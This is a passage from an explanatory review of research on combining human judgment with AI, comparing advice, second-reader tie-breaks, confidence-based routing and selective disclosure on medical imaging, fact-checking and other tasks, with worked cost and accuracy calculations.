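### What happens in a disagreement

When the AI contradicted them, people who received its advice mostly kept their own answers. In these cases, they accepted 34% of its right answers and rejected 80% of its wrong ones, while tie-breakers accepted 71% of the right answers and rejected 47% of the wrong ones.

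The table applies these rates to the 34 disagreements in an average 100 cases.

| How the disagreement is settled | Right decisions, AI right (21 cases) | Right decisions, AI wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person's answer stands | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The first person decides with advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI's answer stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

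The tie-break gets 3.5 more cases right than advice. This is slightly less than the measured gain because the averages are rounded. But always following the AI, which is the same as using it alone, does just as well as the tie-break.

Berger and colleagues give two explanations for the weakness of advice, that people can't discriminate well enough between right and wrong advice and that they accept too little of it. Both are true, but only the second explains much of the tie-break's advantage. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 for advised people and 0.48 for tie-breakers, so tie-breakers were barely better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The values of c are 0.63 and −0.31, which means tie-breakers sided with the AI far more often. These values come from averages over very different tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

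With a d′ of 0.43 and the best possible bias, an advised person would settle 21.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, accepting about 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong. Persuading people to accept advice more often could therefore have recovered most of the accuracy that advice lost in these datasets, but only because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. To do much better, people would have to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

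The main advantage of a tie-break over an instruction to defer is that nobody needs to know in advance how much to rely on the AI. On the news headlines, the AI was ChatGPT 3.5, which was often unsure about true headlines. Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as wrong, which put its accuracy at 52%. Always following it would have been close to a coin toss, but the tie-break still did slightly better than advice.

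Across the ten datasets, the tie-break was 10.4 points more accurate than advice on cases the AI got right and 11.9 points less accurate on cases it got wrong. The tie-break was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those two gaps stayed the same, advice would be more accurate once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. Advice may also be safer when the AI's errors do much more harm than the errors it prevents.

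### When advice does better

The clearest exceptions come from the hotel reviews, on which the AI was 87% accurate and a tie-breaker was practically guessing. By the formula, a tie-break should be about 69% accurate. A person who accepted just over half of the advice that contradicted them, chosen at random, would be as accurate.

In the main comparison, people accepted too little of the AI's advice for advice to win, and the tie-break won by 6.7 points. When the display also stated the AI's accuracy, advice won by 6.0 points. Advice also won by 4.1 points when the display added a heatmap of the influential words, and by 1.2 points when it added example reviews, though that last result is much less certain. If people are much worse at a task than the AI and a sentence about its accuracy makes them defer to it, collecting second opinions from equally poor judges makes little sense.

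These displays were part of a second comparison, which tested the tie-break against 16 versions of advice that added explanations or other information. The tie-break did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. The 11 wins overstate its lead. Three came from the hotel reviews, where people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's verdict, so they had no answer to accept. In another four, the odds that the tie-break was ahead by more than one percentage point were only slightly better than even. The larger skin cancer study, in which explanations did not improve the dermatologists' accuracy, was among the stronger results.

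Whether advice or a tie-break works better can also depend on who breaks the tie. In the datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided the people into thirds by unaided accuracy. The table shows how much better a person did in a tie-break than with advice.

| First person | Tie-breaker from the lowest third | Tie-breaker from the middle third | Tie-breaker from the top third |
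|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −1.0 points | +9.3 points | +17.0 points |
| Middle third | −3.3 points | +3.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Top third | −2.9 points | +2.1 points | +5.6 points |

A clinic whose only available second readers are its weakest should prefer advice to a tie-break. The gains from strong tie-breakers are probably somewhat inflated, because the same answers both put people in the top third and served as their tie-breaks, and some of those people will have been lucky on these cases.

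The signal detection model correctly predicted which protocol would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons, including those with explained advice and those split by skill. This is good evidence that the model's simplifications matter little when it is used to choose the better protocol. But Berger and colleagues took the acceptance rates from the same data, so the model was explaining results more than forecasting them. The model also assumes that errors are independent, an assumption Berger and colleagues had dropped in their earlier work on the hybrid confirmation tree.

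In all ten datasets, people received advice from the AI but could not question it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) suggests that this matters. People working with an AI improved by 16 to 24 percentage points, and gained even on problems that the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, with one-way advice, teams gained nothing when the AI was wrong. The tie-break's lead may therefore shrink or disappear when people can work through a problem with the AI, but the ten datasets can't show whether it does.

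### Five protocols on four medical tasks

Comparisons of advice and tie-breaks usually leave out the order in which advice arrives. *Five Degrees of Separation* includes it. Cabitza and colleagues compared people alone, AI alone, AI-first advice, human-first advice and the tie-break on four kinds of medical case:

- Fourteen radiologists judged 240 knee MRIs, half with AI-first and half with human-first advice.
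- Forty-four medical professionals in Siena classified 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers randomly assigned them to one order or the other.
- Sixteen orthopaedists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine, with human-first advice.
- In the largest study, 256 endoscopists and trainees assessed up to 90 short videos of the digestive tract, also with human-first advice.

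The researchers also drew up a chart for choosing a protocol from three numbers: human accuracy h, AI accuracy m and "appropriate reliance" R, which is meant to capture how well people tell when to follow the AI. The chart selects whichever of these gives the highest value:

- people alone = h
- AI alone = m
- AI-first advice = the larger of R and m
- human-first advice = hm + [h(1−m) + (1−h)m]R
- tie-break = hm + [h(1−m) + (1−h)m]h

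The last formula is the familiar tie-break formula, rearranged. The last two formulas differ only in their final factor, so a tie-break is the better choice in the chart than human-first advice whenever h is greater than R, meaning that a fresh person settles disagreements better than the advised one.

The table gives the measured accuracy and, in brackets, what the formulas predict from the paper's inputs.

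| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI-first advice | 84% (80%) | 82% (84%) | not tested | not tested |
| Human-first advice | 77% (70%) | 66% (78%) | 88% (77%) | 80% (80%) |
| Tie-break | 87% (87%) | 63% (64%) | 89% (88%) | 85% (88%) |
| Appropriate reliance (R) | 27% | 84% | 45% | 51% |

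The endoscopy predictions use accuracies of 76% for people and 84% for the AI. These are the paper's listed inputs, and they differ slightly from the figures in its results.

The tie-break was the most accurate protocol on three tasks. On the ECGs, AI-first advice was the most accurate, and the tie-break was less accurate than the AI alone. People were 54% accurate on the ECGs and the AI was 70% accurate. If two people err independently, they are right only about 58% of the time when they agree, so letting them overrule the AI lowers accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no protocol is best everywhere, and the ECG result supports this.

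The chart correctly predicted the most accurate tested protocol on all four tasks, but it did much worse at predicting how accurate the other protocols would be. Human-first advice was 11 points more accurate than predicted on the X-rays and 12 points less accurate than predicted on the ECGs. The tie-break formula was never off by more than about three points. This is unsurprising because the formula needs only h and m, and nobody has to react to advice in a tie-break.

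### Why the chart misses

The problem is largely with R. The human-first formula requires the share of *disagreements* that people settle correctly, but the paper defines R as a share of *all* cases. It counts cases in which people rightly switched to the AI's answer, cases in which they rightly kept their own, and cases in which the two already agreed and the person's confidence moved in the right direction, which may be desirable but doesn't change the answer.

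Campagner and colleagues later published counts of every combination of first answer, AI answer and final answer in the same studies. On the X-rays, readers settled 83 of 97 disagreements correctly (86%), although R was 45%. On the ECGs, they settled 142 of 256 correctly (55%), although R was 84%. The next table replaces R with the two acceptance rates from those counts.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Human-first advice, recalculated | Measured |
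|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 16% | 91% | 78% | 77% |
| ECG | 41% | 86% | 65% | 66% |
| Spine X-ray | 81% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Endoscopy | 35% | 82% | 81% | 80% |

The large misses disappear, which shows that the original input was the wrong one. It doesn't show that the formula can forecast, because the rates come from the same answers it is reproducing. Most of the remaining gap on the X-rays arises because readers dropped 16 right answers and 10 wrong ones that the AI had agreed with, which the formula assumes nobody does.

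With R corrected, the chart also no longer matches every result. It would now put human-first advice ahead of the tie-break on the X-rays, at 91% to 88%, although the tie-break was actually ahead by a point. It would put AI-first advice on the ECGs at 70%, the same as the AI alone and 12 points below the measured figure. The X-ray error is trivial, since a single image changes each reader's score by almost six points, but the ECG error is not.

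More seriously, the AI-first formula assumes the team is at least as accurate as the AI alone, because a person could always follow the AI blindly. The chart can therefore never rank the AI alone above AI-first advice. In practice, people don't follow the AI blindly, and in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations typically performed worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person.

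The ECG result is hard to explain. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be right in about 86% of cases. To reach 82% accuracy, the AI-first group would then have had to settle about nine in ten disagreements correctly, compared with 55% in the human-first group. The experiments on order found differences of only a few points. The two groups also consisted of different people reading only 20 ECGs, and the AI-first group gave no unaided answers, so we can't tell whether it was stronger to begin with. The result is a good reason to test AI-first advice on such a task, but it is weak evidence that accuracy would reach 82% again.

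The tie-break figures also need care, because Cabitza and colleagues simulated them by repeatedly drawing two people's unaided answers to the same case. No one received a disputed case to resolve. Running the simulation more times would narrow the tie-break's confidence intervals without adding any readers or cases. The claims that the tie-break was "significantly" better on the MRIs and endoscopy videos are therefore weaker than they look, though its three-point leads over the next-best protocol are plausible.

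### Stubborn people and dominant machines

Campagner and colleagues used the same counts, plus another study of colonoscopy videos, to ask when human-first advice is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. Counting the three endoscopy tasks separately, this was true in three of seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the people. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

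The counts from those four studies suggest nearly the opposite. People rejected 85% to 91% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but they failed to beat the AI because they accepted only 16% to 41% of the right advice. The knee radiologists overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Encouraging such people to be more sceptical would make them less accurate. This matches the ten-dataset comparison, where reluctance to accept advice was the main difference between advised people and tie-breakers.

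This is also a reason to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls these rates "relative AI-reliance" and "relative self-reliance". A single score would hide the difference between the knee radiologists, who accepted hardly any advice, and a group that accepted almost all of it.

### Dependence and loss of skill

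Accuracy and the number of readings don't measure what happens if the software fails or people lose the ability to work without it. Cabitza and colleagues add a qualitative table that rates each protocol on dependence (how badly a sudden failure of the AI would disrupt the work), interaction with the AI and the risk of losing skills. Dependence and the risk of skill loss are highest when the AI works alone, because no decision is possible without the software and nobody practises. People working alone face neither problem. Human-first advice creates less dependence than AI-first advice because readers routinely reach a full judgment before they see the AI's answer.

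These are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They suggest using them to choose between protocols that are about equally accurate, and on the X-rays they would choose human-first advice over the tie-break because it may carry a lower risk of skill loss. That choice is debatable, because a tie-break has every reader work unaided on every case they see, and the researchers say elsewhere that it reduces dependence and the erosion of skills. A better argument for human-first advice on the X-rays is that it takes less effort. It was one point less accurate than the tie-break, which needed a second orthopaedist on 39% of the cases.

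The tie-break formula can also show how good an AI a clinic needs. Solving it for m gives

minimum AI accuracy = (target accuracy − h²) / [2h(1−h)]

If doctors are 85% accurate and a clinic wants 90%, a 70% accurate AI is enough, provided errors are independent. Shared errors would raise the requirement, so the clinic should check how much errors overlap before relying on the 70% figure to buy cheaper software.

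### Running a pilot

Published reliance rates are a poor guide for a particular hospital. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used people without relevant expertise. The experiments also defined reliance in three ways. Ten looked at whether final decisions were right or wrong relative to the advice, ten looked at what people did after an initial disagreement, and two used the full set of eight combinations that Campagner and colleagues count. Only the second and third definitions need a recorded first answer from the person, which AI-first advice doesn't provide.

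Cabitza and colleagues give a formula that clinics can use without a pilot. To reach a target accuracy F with an AI of accuracy m, people's final answers must match the AI's in at least F + m − 1 of all cases. If the target is 90% and the AI is 80% accurate, they must match in at least 70% of cases. Reaching this minimum does not guarantee the target accuracy, because people may agree with the AI when it is wrong.

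A small pilot can measure the necessary quantities for human-first advice and the tie-break together:

1. Take a random sample of ordinary cases whose true outcome is known or will become known. Keep the usual mix of cases, or reweight the results if the sample contains extra positives.
2. Have two people judge every case independently, without AI. Record their answers and the time they take. If senior staff would break ties in practice, they should be the second readers here.
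3. Run the AI separately, at the operating threshold planned for real use.
4. Show the AI's answer to the first reader, who confirms or revises. Record the final answer and the extra time. The second reader never sees it.
5. Give AI-first advice on a separate, randomly chosen set of cases or to a randomly chosen group of readers.
6. Compare all the protocols with people alone and the AI alone, and report missed cases and false alarms separately.

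The first four steps provide h, m, the disagreement rate and both acceptance rates. They also show how often the intended tie-breakers settle real disputes correctly, so there is no need to assume that errors are independent. Step 5 is worth doing if AI-first advice is a serious option. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that human-first data are enough to estimate every protocol, including AI-first advice, but in their own ECG study AI-first advice was 16 points more accurate than human-first.

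When testing a human-AI team, people can easily leave out the comparison with the AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) describes clinical data in which doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but not better than the AI alone. Anyone running a pilot that compared only doctors with and without AI would have approved the combination.

### Counting the cost of second readings

Let t be the share of disagreements that the tie-breaker settles correctly and s the share that the advised person does. If nobody drops an answer that the AI shares, the two protocols differ only in those disagreements, and each one costs the tie-break a second reading. So

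second readings per extra right answer = 1 / (t − s)

The disagreement rate cancels out, so it affects the total effort and the total gain but not whether a second reading is worth the effort. In the ten datasets, t was about 62% and s about 52%, which means roughly ten readings per extra right answer, or eight using the measured gain.

To convert this to time, suppose that a first reading takes 3 minutes, looking at the AI's answer takes half a minute, and a tie-break takes 4 minutes. Suppose also that the first reader sees the AI's answer only when it differs from their own. With the average rates from the ten datasets, 1,000 cases would give these results.

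| | Right answers | First readings | Second looks or readings | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 690 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 hours |
| Human-first advice | 735 | 1,000 | 340 looks | 53 hours |
| Tie-break | 770 | 1,000 | 340 readings | 73 hours |
| AI alone | 770 | 0 | 0 | 0 hours |

The tie-break gets 35 more cases right than advice but takes about 20 more hours of specialists' time, or 34 minutes per extra correct case. That is little time for finding a cancer early but a lot for judging a beer review correctly. Specialists might also achieve more by using those hours elsewhere, for example to shorten the waiting list.

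Pilots need many cases, because only those in which the AI and the first reader disagree help to compare the protocols. At the average rates above, the AI would contradict the first reader correctly in about 63 of 300 cases and wrongly in about 39. Each acceptance rate would then be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, and the difference in accuracy between the protocols by about five. A hospital would need around 1,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.5 points, or more if a few unusual readers judged most of them. A pilot of 300 can still reveal a large problem, such as readers who accept hardly any advice.

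Picking the protocol or threshold that scores best on a set of cases also makes it look more accurate than it is, because one that got lucky on those cases is more likely to come first. The simplest remedy is to make the choice using half of the cases and measure the winner's accuracy on the other half. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a stricter method for rules that let an AI release some answers without review. Experts check a fixed number of pilot answers, produced at randomly assigned thresholds, and the method tests all the candidate rules together. From those that pass, it selects the one expected to automate the most work. The organisation decides in advance the maximum error rate among released answers, such as 5%, and the maximum chance of choosing a rule that exceeds that rate, such as 10%.

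A hospital that uses one protocol cannot see how the alternatives would have performed. If it adopts AI-first advice, for example, it stops learning how its doctors would have done alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* proposes repeating a random share of the work without AI and another share without people, and spending more of the budget on whichever comparison is less certain. Under a tie-break, first readers still give unaided answers, so the hospital needs fewer of these repeats. But it also needs to send a second reader a random sample of the cases where the first reader and the AI agree, because the protocol never rechecks them. Otherwise, errors that the first reader shares with the AI would come to light only when the patient returned.

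## Routing cases by the AI's confidence

Advice and tie-breaks need at least one human reading on every case. Routing needs fewer readings because the AI decides some cases alone. The people who judge the rest may or may not see the AI's assessment.

### The rule and the cost of a reading

Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a case is positive. If the AI decides alone, it calls the case positive when x is above one half and negative otherwise, so it is right with probability max(x, 1−x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person judges such a case correctly, and let c be the cost of one human reading, measured in correct decisions. The AI should decide alone when

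max(x, 1−x) > V(x) − c

A cost of 0.02 means a hospital is willing to do up to 50 readings to get one more case right. The next table applies the rule to 1,000 invented scans, grouped by the AI's confidence in its answer.

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI right | Radiologist right | Right answers gained per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 396 | 376 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 182 | 0.01 |
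| 80% | 150 | 120 | 129 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 150 | 105 | 123 | 0.12 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 80 | 0.25 |

As readings become more expensive, the hospital passes on fewer groups.

| Cost of a reading (c) | Scans passed on | Human readings per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confidence of 90% or less | 0.60 | 91.0% |
| 0.02 | Confidence of 80% or less | 0.40 | 90.8% |
| 0.10 | Confidence of 70% or less | 0.25 | 89.9% |
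| 0.20 | Confidence of 55% | 0.10 | 88.1% |
| 0.30 | None | 0 | 85.6% |

Radiologists would be 89.0% accurate if they read all 1,000 scans, so giving them only the quarter the AI is least certain about produces better results with a quarter of the work. The most useful 100 readings add 25 right answers. Requiring each reading to add at least 0.02 right answers on average rules out 200 readings, which would together add only two. Even if radiologists had unlimited time, they should not decide the scans on which the AI is 99% confident, because they would get 20 more of them wrong than the AI would.

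The rule depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated. If the AI were right on only 90% of the scans it rated at 99%, it would get 360 of those 400 right, and the radiologists would do better. The hospital might not find out, because no radiologist reads those scans.

The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a screening programme considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the AI estimates a 3% chance that a scan shows cancer. The expected harm of clearing the scan is equal to 1.5 false alarms, and that of recalling the woman is equal to 0.97. The AI is 97% sure that the scan is clear, but the choice between clearing and recalling is fairly close, so this is a good scan to pass to a human.

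### Learning to defer

To use the rule, a hospital has to know how accurate people are on each kind of case. "Learning to defer" methods estimate this from records of human answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces these methods to 1957 work on classifiers that can decline to answer.

In the standard method, which Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, developers need a set of cases with both the true answer and an expert's answer. The model produces a score for each possible answer and one more score for "defer". Training raises the score of the true answer on every case, and raises the "defer" score only on cases that the expert got right. In use, the highest score wins. A perfectly trained model would pass on a case when

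probability that the expert is right ≥ probability that the model's best answer is right

This is the routing rule with c set to zero, except that both probabilities can depend on everything in the case, not just the AI's confidence. The model could learn, for example, that a radiologist is good at spotting fractures but often misses small nodules.

People can also decide for themselves where to trust the AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 crowdworkers write keyword rules for moderating online comments. An AI trained to detect toxic comments then acted only on comments that contained one of the keywords. A larger share of the comments it flagged were toxic than when it worked alone. The combination also beat the keyword rules alone when the AI had been trained on similar comments, but did worse than the rules alone when the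 training data was of a different kind.

### When human accuracy changes

Most learning-to-defer methods assume that a person's accuracy on a given case is fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the radiologists' accuracy in the invented example fell by 11 points, they would have a clear advantage over the AI only on the scans where its confidence was 55%. A system trained on their early-morning results would keep sending them scans that the AI should decide.

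Mou and colleagues therefore give the model a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right, so it can send the person fewer cases when they tire. This worked better than the standard method on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts whose accuracy drifted were simulated. The method also requires someone to find out whether each answer was right, which can take years in cancer screening.

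Routing can itself change human accuracy by changing the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of choosing which cases to defer, using a model that had to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training images showed one. When the target was to defer 10% of all cases, the three methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the condition were as rare in the test images, it would appear in about one in seven of the X-rays sent to radiologists, compared with one in 31 overall.

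Pesenti and colleagues tested how a lopsided mix affects people by asking 226 participants to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not. Participants who saw mostly one class, whether smooth or not, were less accurate on that class than those who saw a more balanced set. They probably expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, as students do in multiple-choice exams. That explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and radiologists may be less easily unsettled than volunteers looking at galaxies. But the result means a hospital can't safely estimate V(x) from an ordinary mix of cases and then send its radiologists a very different one.

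### A fact-checking experiment in two stages

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured V(x) while people were using AI. They then predicted how different routing policies would perform and tested the predictions on new people.

The task was to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The database held 41,969 statements, 65.4% of them true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" as its next word and recalibrated them against the known answers. Online participants could search Google before entering a probability on a slider, and an answer above 50% counted as "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities.

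In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were 73.5% accurate and the AI alone was 73.3% accurate, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by adopting its answer. If human effort isn't counted, the routing rule therefore gives the AI all the statements in those two ranges.

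In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies in random order.

| Policy | AI decides alone when its probability is | What people see on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, AI shown | Below 33% or above 69% | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Routing, AI hidden | Up to 39%, or 68% and above | That 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
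| No routing, AI shown | Never | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No routing, "stoplight" | Never | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No routing, AI hidden | Never | That 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The two routing predictions were easier to get right because the AI decided more than half of the statements. For those statements, Agarwal and colleagues calculated accuracy from the AI's calibrated probabilities in both the prediction and the result, so only the human part of the prediction could be wrong. Taken together, the five prediction errors were somewhat larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.01), partly because people in the second stage were slightly less accurate than those in the first, even under the same policy.

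The predictions were still much better than those of the usual approach, which estimates human accuracy from people working without AI. That approach would have predicted 61% accuracy on statements with the low stoplight signal, where measured accuracy was 73%, and 74% on those with the high signal, where it was 78%.

The two approaches also predict different accuracy when the AI decides only one kind of case. If it decided only the statements it rated above 58%, people would face a set with far fewer true statements and would know it. No one has tested this policy, but Agarwal and colleagues predict that people would be 65.3% accurate on that set, while the usual approach predicts 61.2%.

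### How much work routing saved

People spent an average of 44.6 seconds per statement when they judged every statement with the AI's probability on screen. Routing reduced the average across all statements, including those the AI decided, to 20.0 seconds with the probability shown and 16.0 seconds with it hidden. Routing with the probability shown was also 2.6 points more accurate than having people judge every statement with the same information.

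Routing raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone and took about 21 minutes of human time per extra right answer. Agarwal and colleagues chose their policies to maximise accuracy, without weighing it against this time. Doing so would narrow the range of statements passed to people. At a probability of 50%, people beat the AI by about 12 points, so if a human reading had to add more than about 0.12 right answers to be worth the time, the AI would decide nearly everything.

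### Why showing the AI's assessment added so little

Showing people the AI's probability for the statements passed on to them raised overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Without routing, showing the probability raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Routing removes the cases where the AI's probability would help people most. On the rest, the probability is near 50%, and human accuracy barely changes across that range.

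The AI's confident assessments could have helped people more if people had combined them better with their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined the two and compared this with the best possible combination. People gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but were much too sure of their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the slightly low weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1.

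In contrast, the radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight but were not overconfident in their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, a hospital and a social media company would need to train their reviewers differently. However, the comparison involves only two experiments with very different tasks.

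People also put in less effort when the AI seemed sure. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated at 100% than on those it rated at 50%. The researchers estimate that the drop in effort made people's own information only 0.1 points less likely to point to the right answer, but 2.7 points less likely for statements the AI rated below 25%. Effort can matter more elsewhere. They cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 field experiment with recruiters, in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40% and made decisions worse overall.

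Exaggerating the AI's confidence to get people to follow it would raise accuracy only while they took the displayed probabilities at face value. In that case, the best exaggeration would bring accuracy to an estimated 74.7% without any routing, compared with 73.5% from showing honest probabilities. Once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%.

### A stronger AI

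Once V(x) is known, researchers can estimate the effect of a new AI without recruiting more people, because only the distribution of the AI's probabilities changes. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, AI shown | 74.1% | 83.0% |
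| Best routing | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Statements passed to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best policy still sends people about one statement in seven, but it is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone, calculated from unrounded figures. Most of those statements are near the edge of the range in which people do better, so each reading improves accuracy only slightly. It would take about 35 readings to get one more statement right, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. Having people decide every statement would be less accurate than using Sol alone, because they would overrule Sol too often.

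Even the 0.4 points may be too high, because the estimate assumes that people would do as well on a statement Sol rates at 50% as on one GPT-4o rates at 50%. GPT-4o had no web access in the experiment, so a quick Google search could settle many of the statements it rated near 50%. Statements that Sol still rates near 50% after searching the web will probably be hard for a person with Google too.

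Some of the remaining errors also come from the database rather than Sol. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found the database's answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all of Sol's apparent errors, Sol would be wrong on roughly 5% of statements instead of 14%, leaving people even less to correct.

### When human and AI evidence overlap

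These predictions all assume that human accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on the policy that produced it. Suppose the AI rates every statement in one pile at 50%, while in another pile it rates half the statements at 0% and half at 100%. If people are told only that half the statements in each pile are true, the assumption implies that they will do equally well on both.

This fails if people and the AI rely on the same evidence. Someone with exactly the AI's information would be guessing on the first pile but get everything right on the second. In general, if the statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people, V(x) will underestimate how well people do when the AI's assessment is hidden.

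The experiment showed a slight sign of this. With no routing and the AI hidden, people were 1.6 points more accurate than predicted, and they did better on statements the AI was confident about. But the overlap was small. Unaided human assessments had a correlation with the AI's of 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. If people and the AI had had identical evidence, accuracy under that policy would have been about 73.5%, compared with the 68.9% measured.

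The choice of the best policy is more reliable than the exact predictions, because it stays the same as long as giving people more information about the AI's assessments does not lower their average accuracy. Radiology is a harder test because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. A hospital that wants to route scans without showing radiologists the AI's assessment should measure accuracy under that policy directly rather than infer it from the accuracy of radiologists who could see the assessment.

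### Choosing when to show advice

Where a person must make every decision, a system can still choose which cases come with AI advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this selective disclosure. For each case they estimate

value of showing advice = chance of a human error without it − chance of a human error with it

The system shows advice only if this value is positive. If it can show advice on only some cases, it picks those with the highest values. Nobody can judge the same case afresh both with and without advice, so estimating the value means comparing answers from different people.

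The best amount of advice varied greatly between two tasks. When people judged whether emails were fraudulent, they were about 79% accurate without advice and 76% with advice on every email. They reached about 81% when the learned policy chose which emails to show advice on, up to 30% of them, though this gain is uncertain because the test set had only about 200 emails. When people sorted blurry images into 16 categories, advice on every image raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and choosing when to show it added at most another point.

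Giacchetta and colleagues also tried showing advice on the cases that were hardest for a classifier. On the emails, accuracy fell steadily as they showed more advice this way. Advice doesn't always help with hard cases, so a system that shows it whenever a case looks difficult may be worse than one that never shows it.

Two studies with 545 people then compared the learned policy with letting people request advice themselves. On the images, accuracy was higher with the policy (80% versus 77%). On the emails, the difference was not significant. People followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it, but 85% of the time when it appeared automatically. If the AI's answer had been final whenever the policy showed it, accuracy on the emails would have risen from 82% to 85%. As in the fact-checking experiment, it would have been better to let the AI decide some of the cases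 on which it only advised people.

### Chest X-rays as human input becomes more expensive

In November 2026, Gao, Pang and colleagues combined the two choices, whether to involve a person and whether to show that person the AI's assessment, in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*. They used readings of 324 X-rays by 159 of the 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR, a dataset that accompanies the earlier chest X-ray experiment. For each X-ray and finding, their policy chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the AI's probability.

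Gao and colleagues trained a model on 259 of the X-rays to predict the score that each option would achieve. The score was 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the truth, so 80% scored 0.8 if the finding was present and 0.2 if it was absent. The policy subtracted a cost c from the predicted scores of the two options that used a radiologist, then chose the option with the highest result, so the same trained model worked for any value of c. The table shows the policy's choices on the other 65 X-rays for two findings: airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest.

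| Cost (c) | Finding | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airspace opacity | 4 | 39 | 22 | 0.795 |
| 0 | Heart and central chest | 14 | 4 | 47 | 0.768 |
| 0.02 | Airspace opacity | 30 | 29 | 6 | 0.774 |
| 0.02 | Heart and central chest | 64 | 0 | 1 | 0.767 |
| 0.05 | Airspace opacity | 60 | 5 | 0 | 0.720 |
| 0.05 | Heart and central chest | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0.768 |
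| 0.10 or 0.20 | Airspace opacity | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0.697 |
| 0.10 or 0.20 | Heart and central chest | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0.768 |

For the heart and central chest, radiologists added nothing measurable, as the AI alone scored the same as a policy that used a radiologist on 51 of the 65 X-rays. For airspace opacity, radiologists raised the score by nearly 0.1. Raising the cost from zero to 0.02 cut the number of readings from 61 to 35 but kept almost four-fifths of that gain. In practice, skipping the reading for only one finding would save little work, because a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check for the other can check for both with little extra effort.

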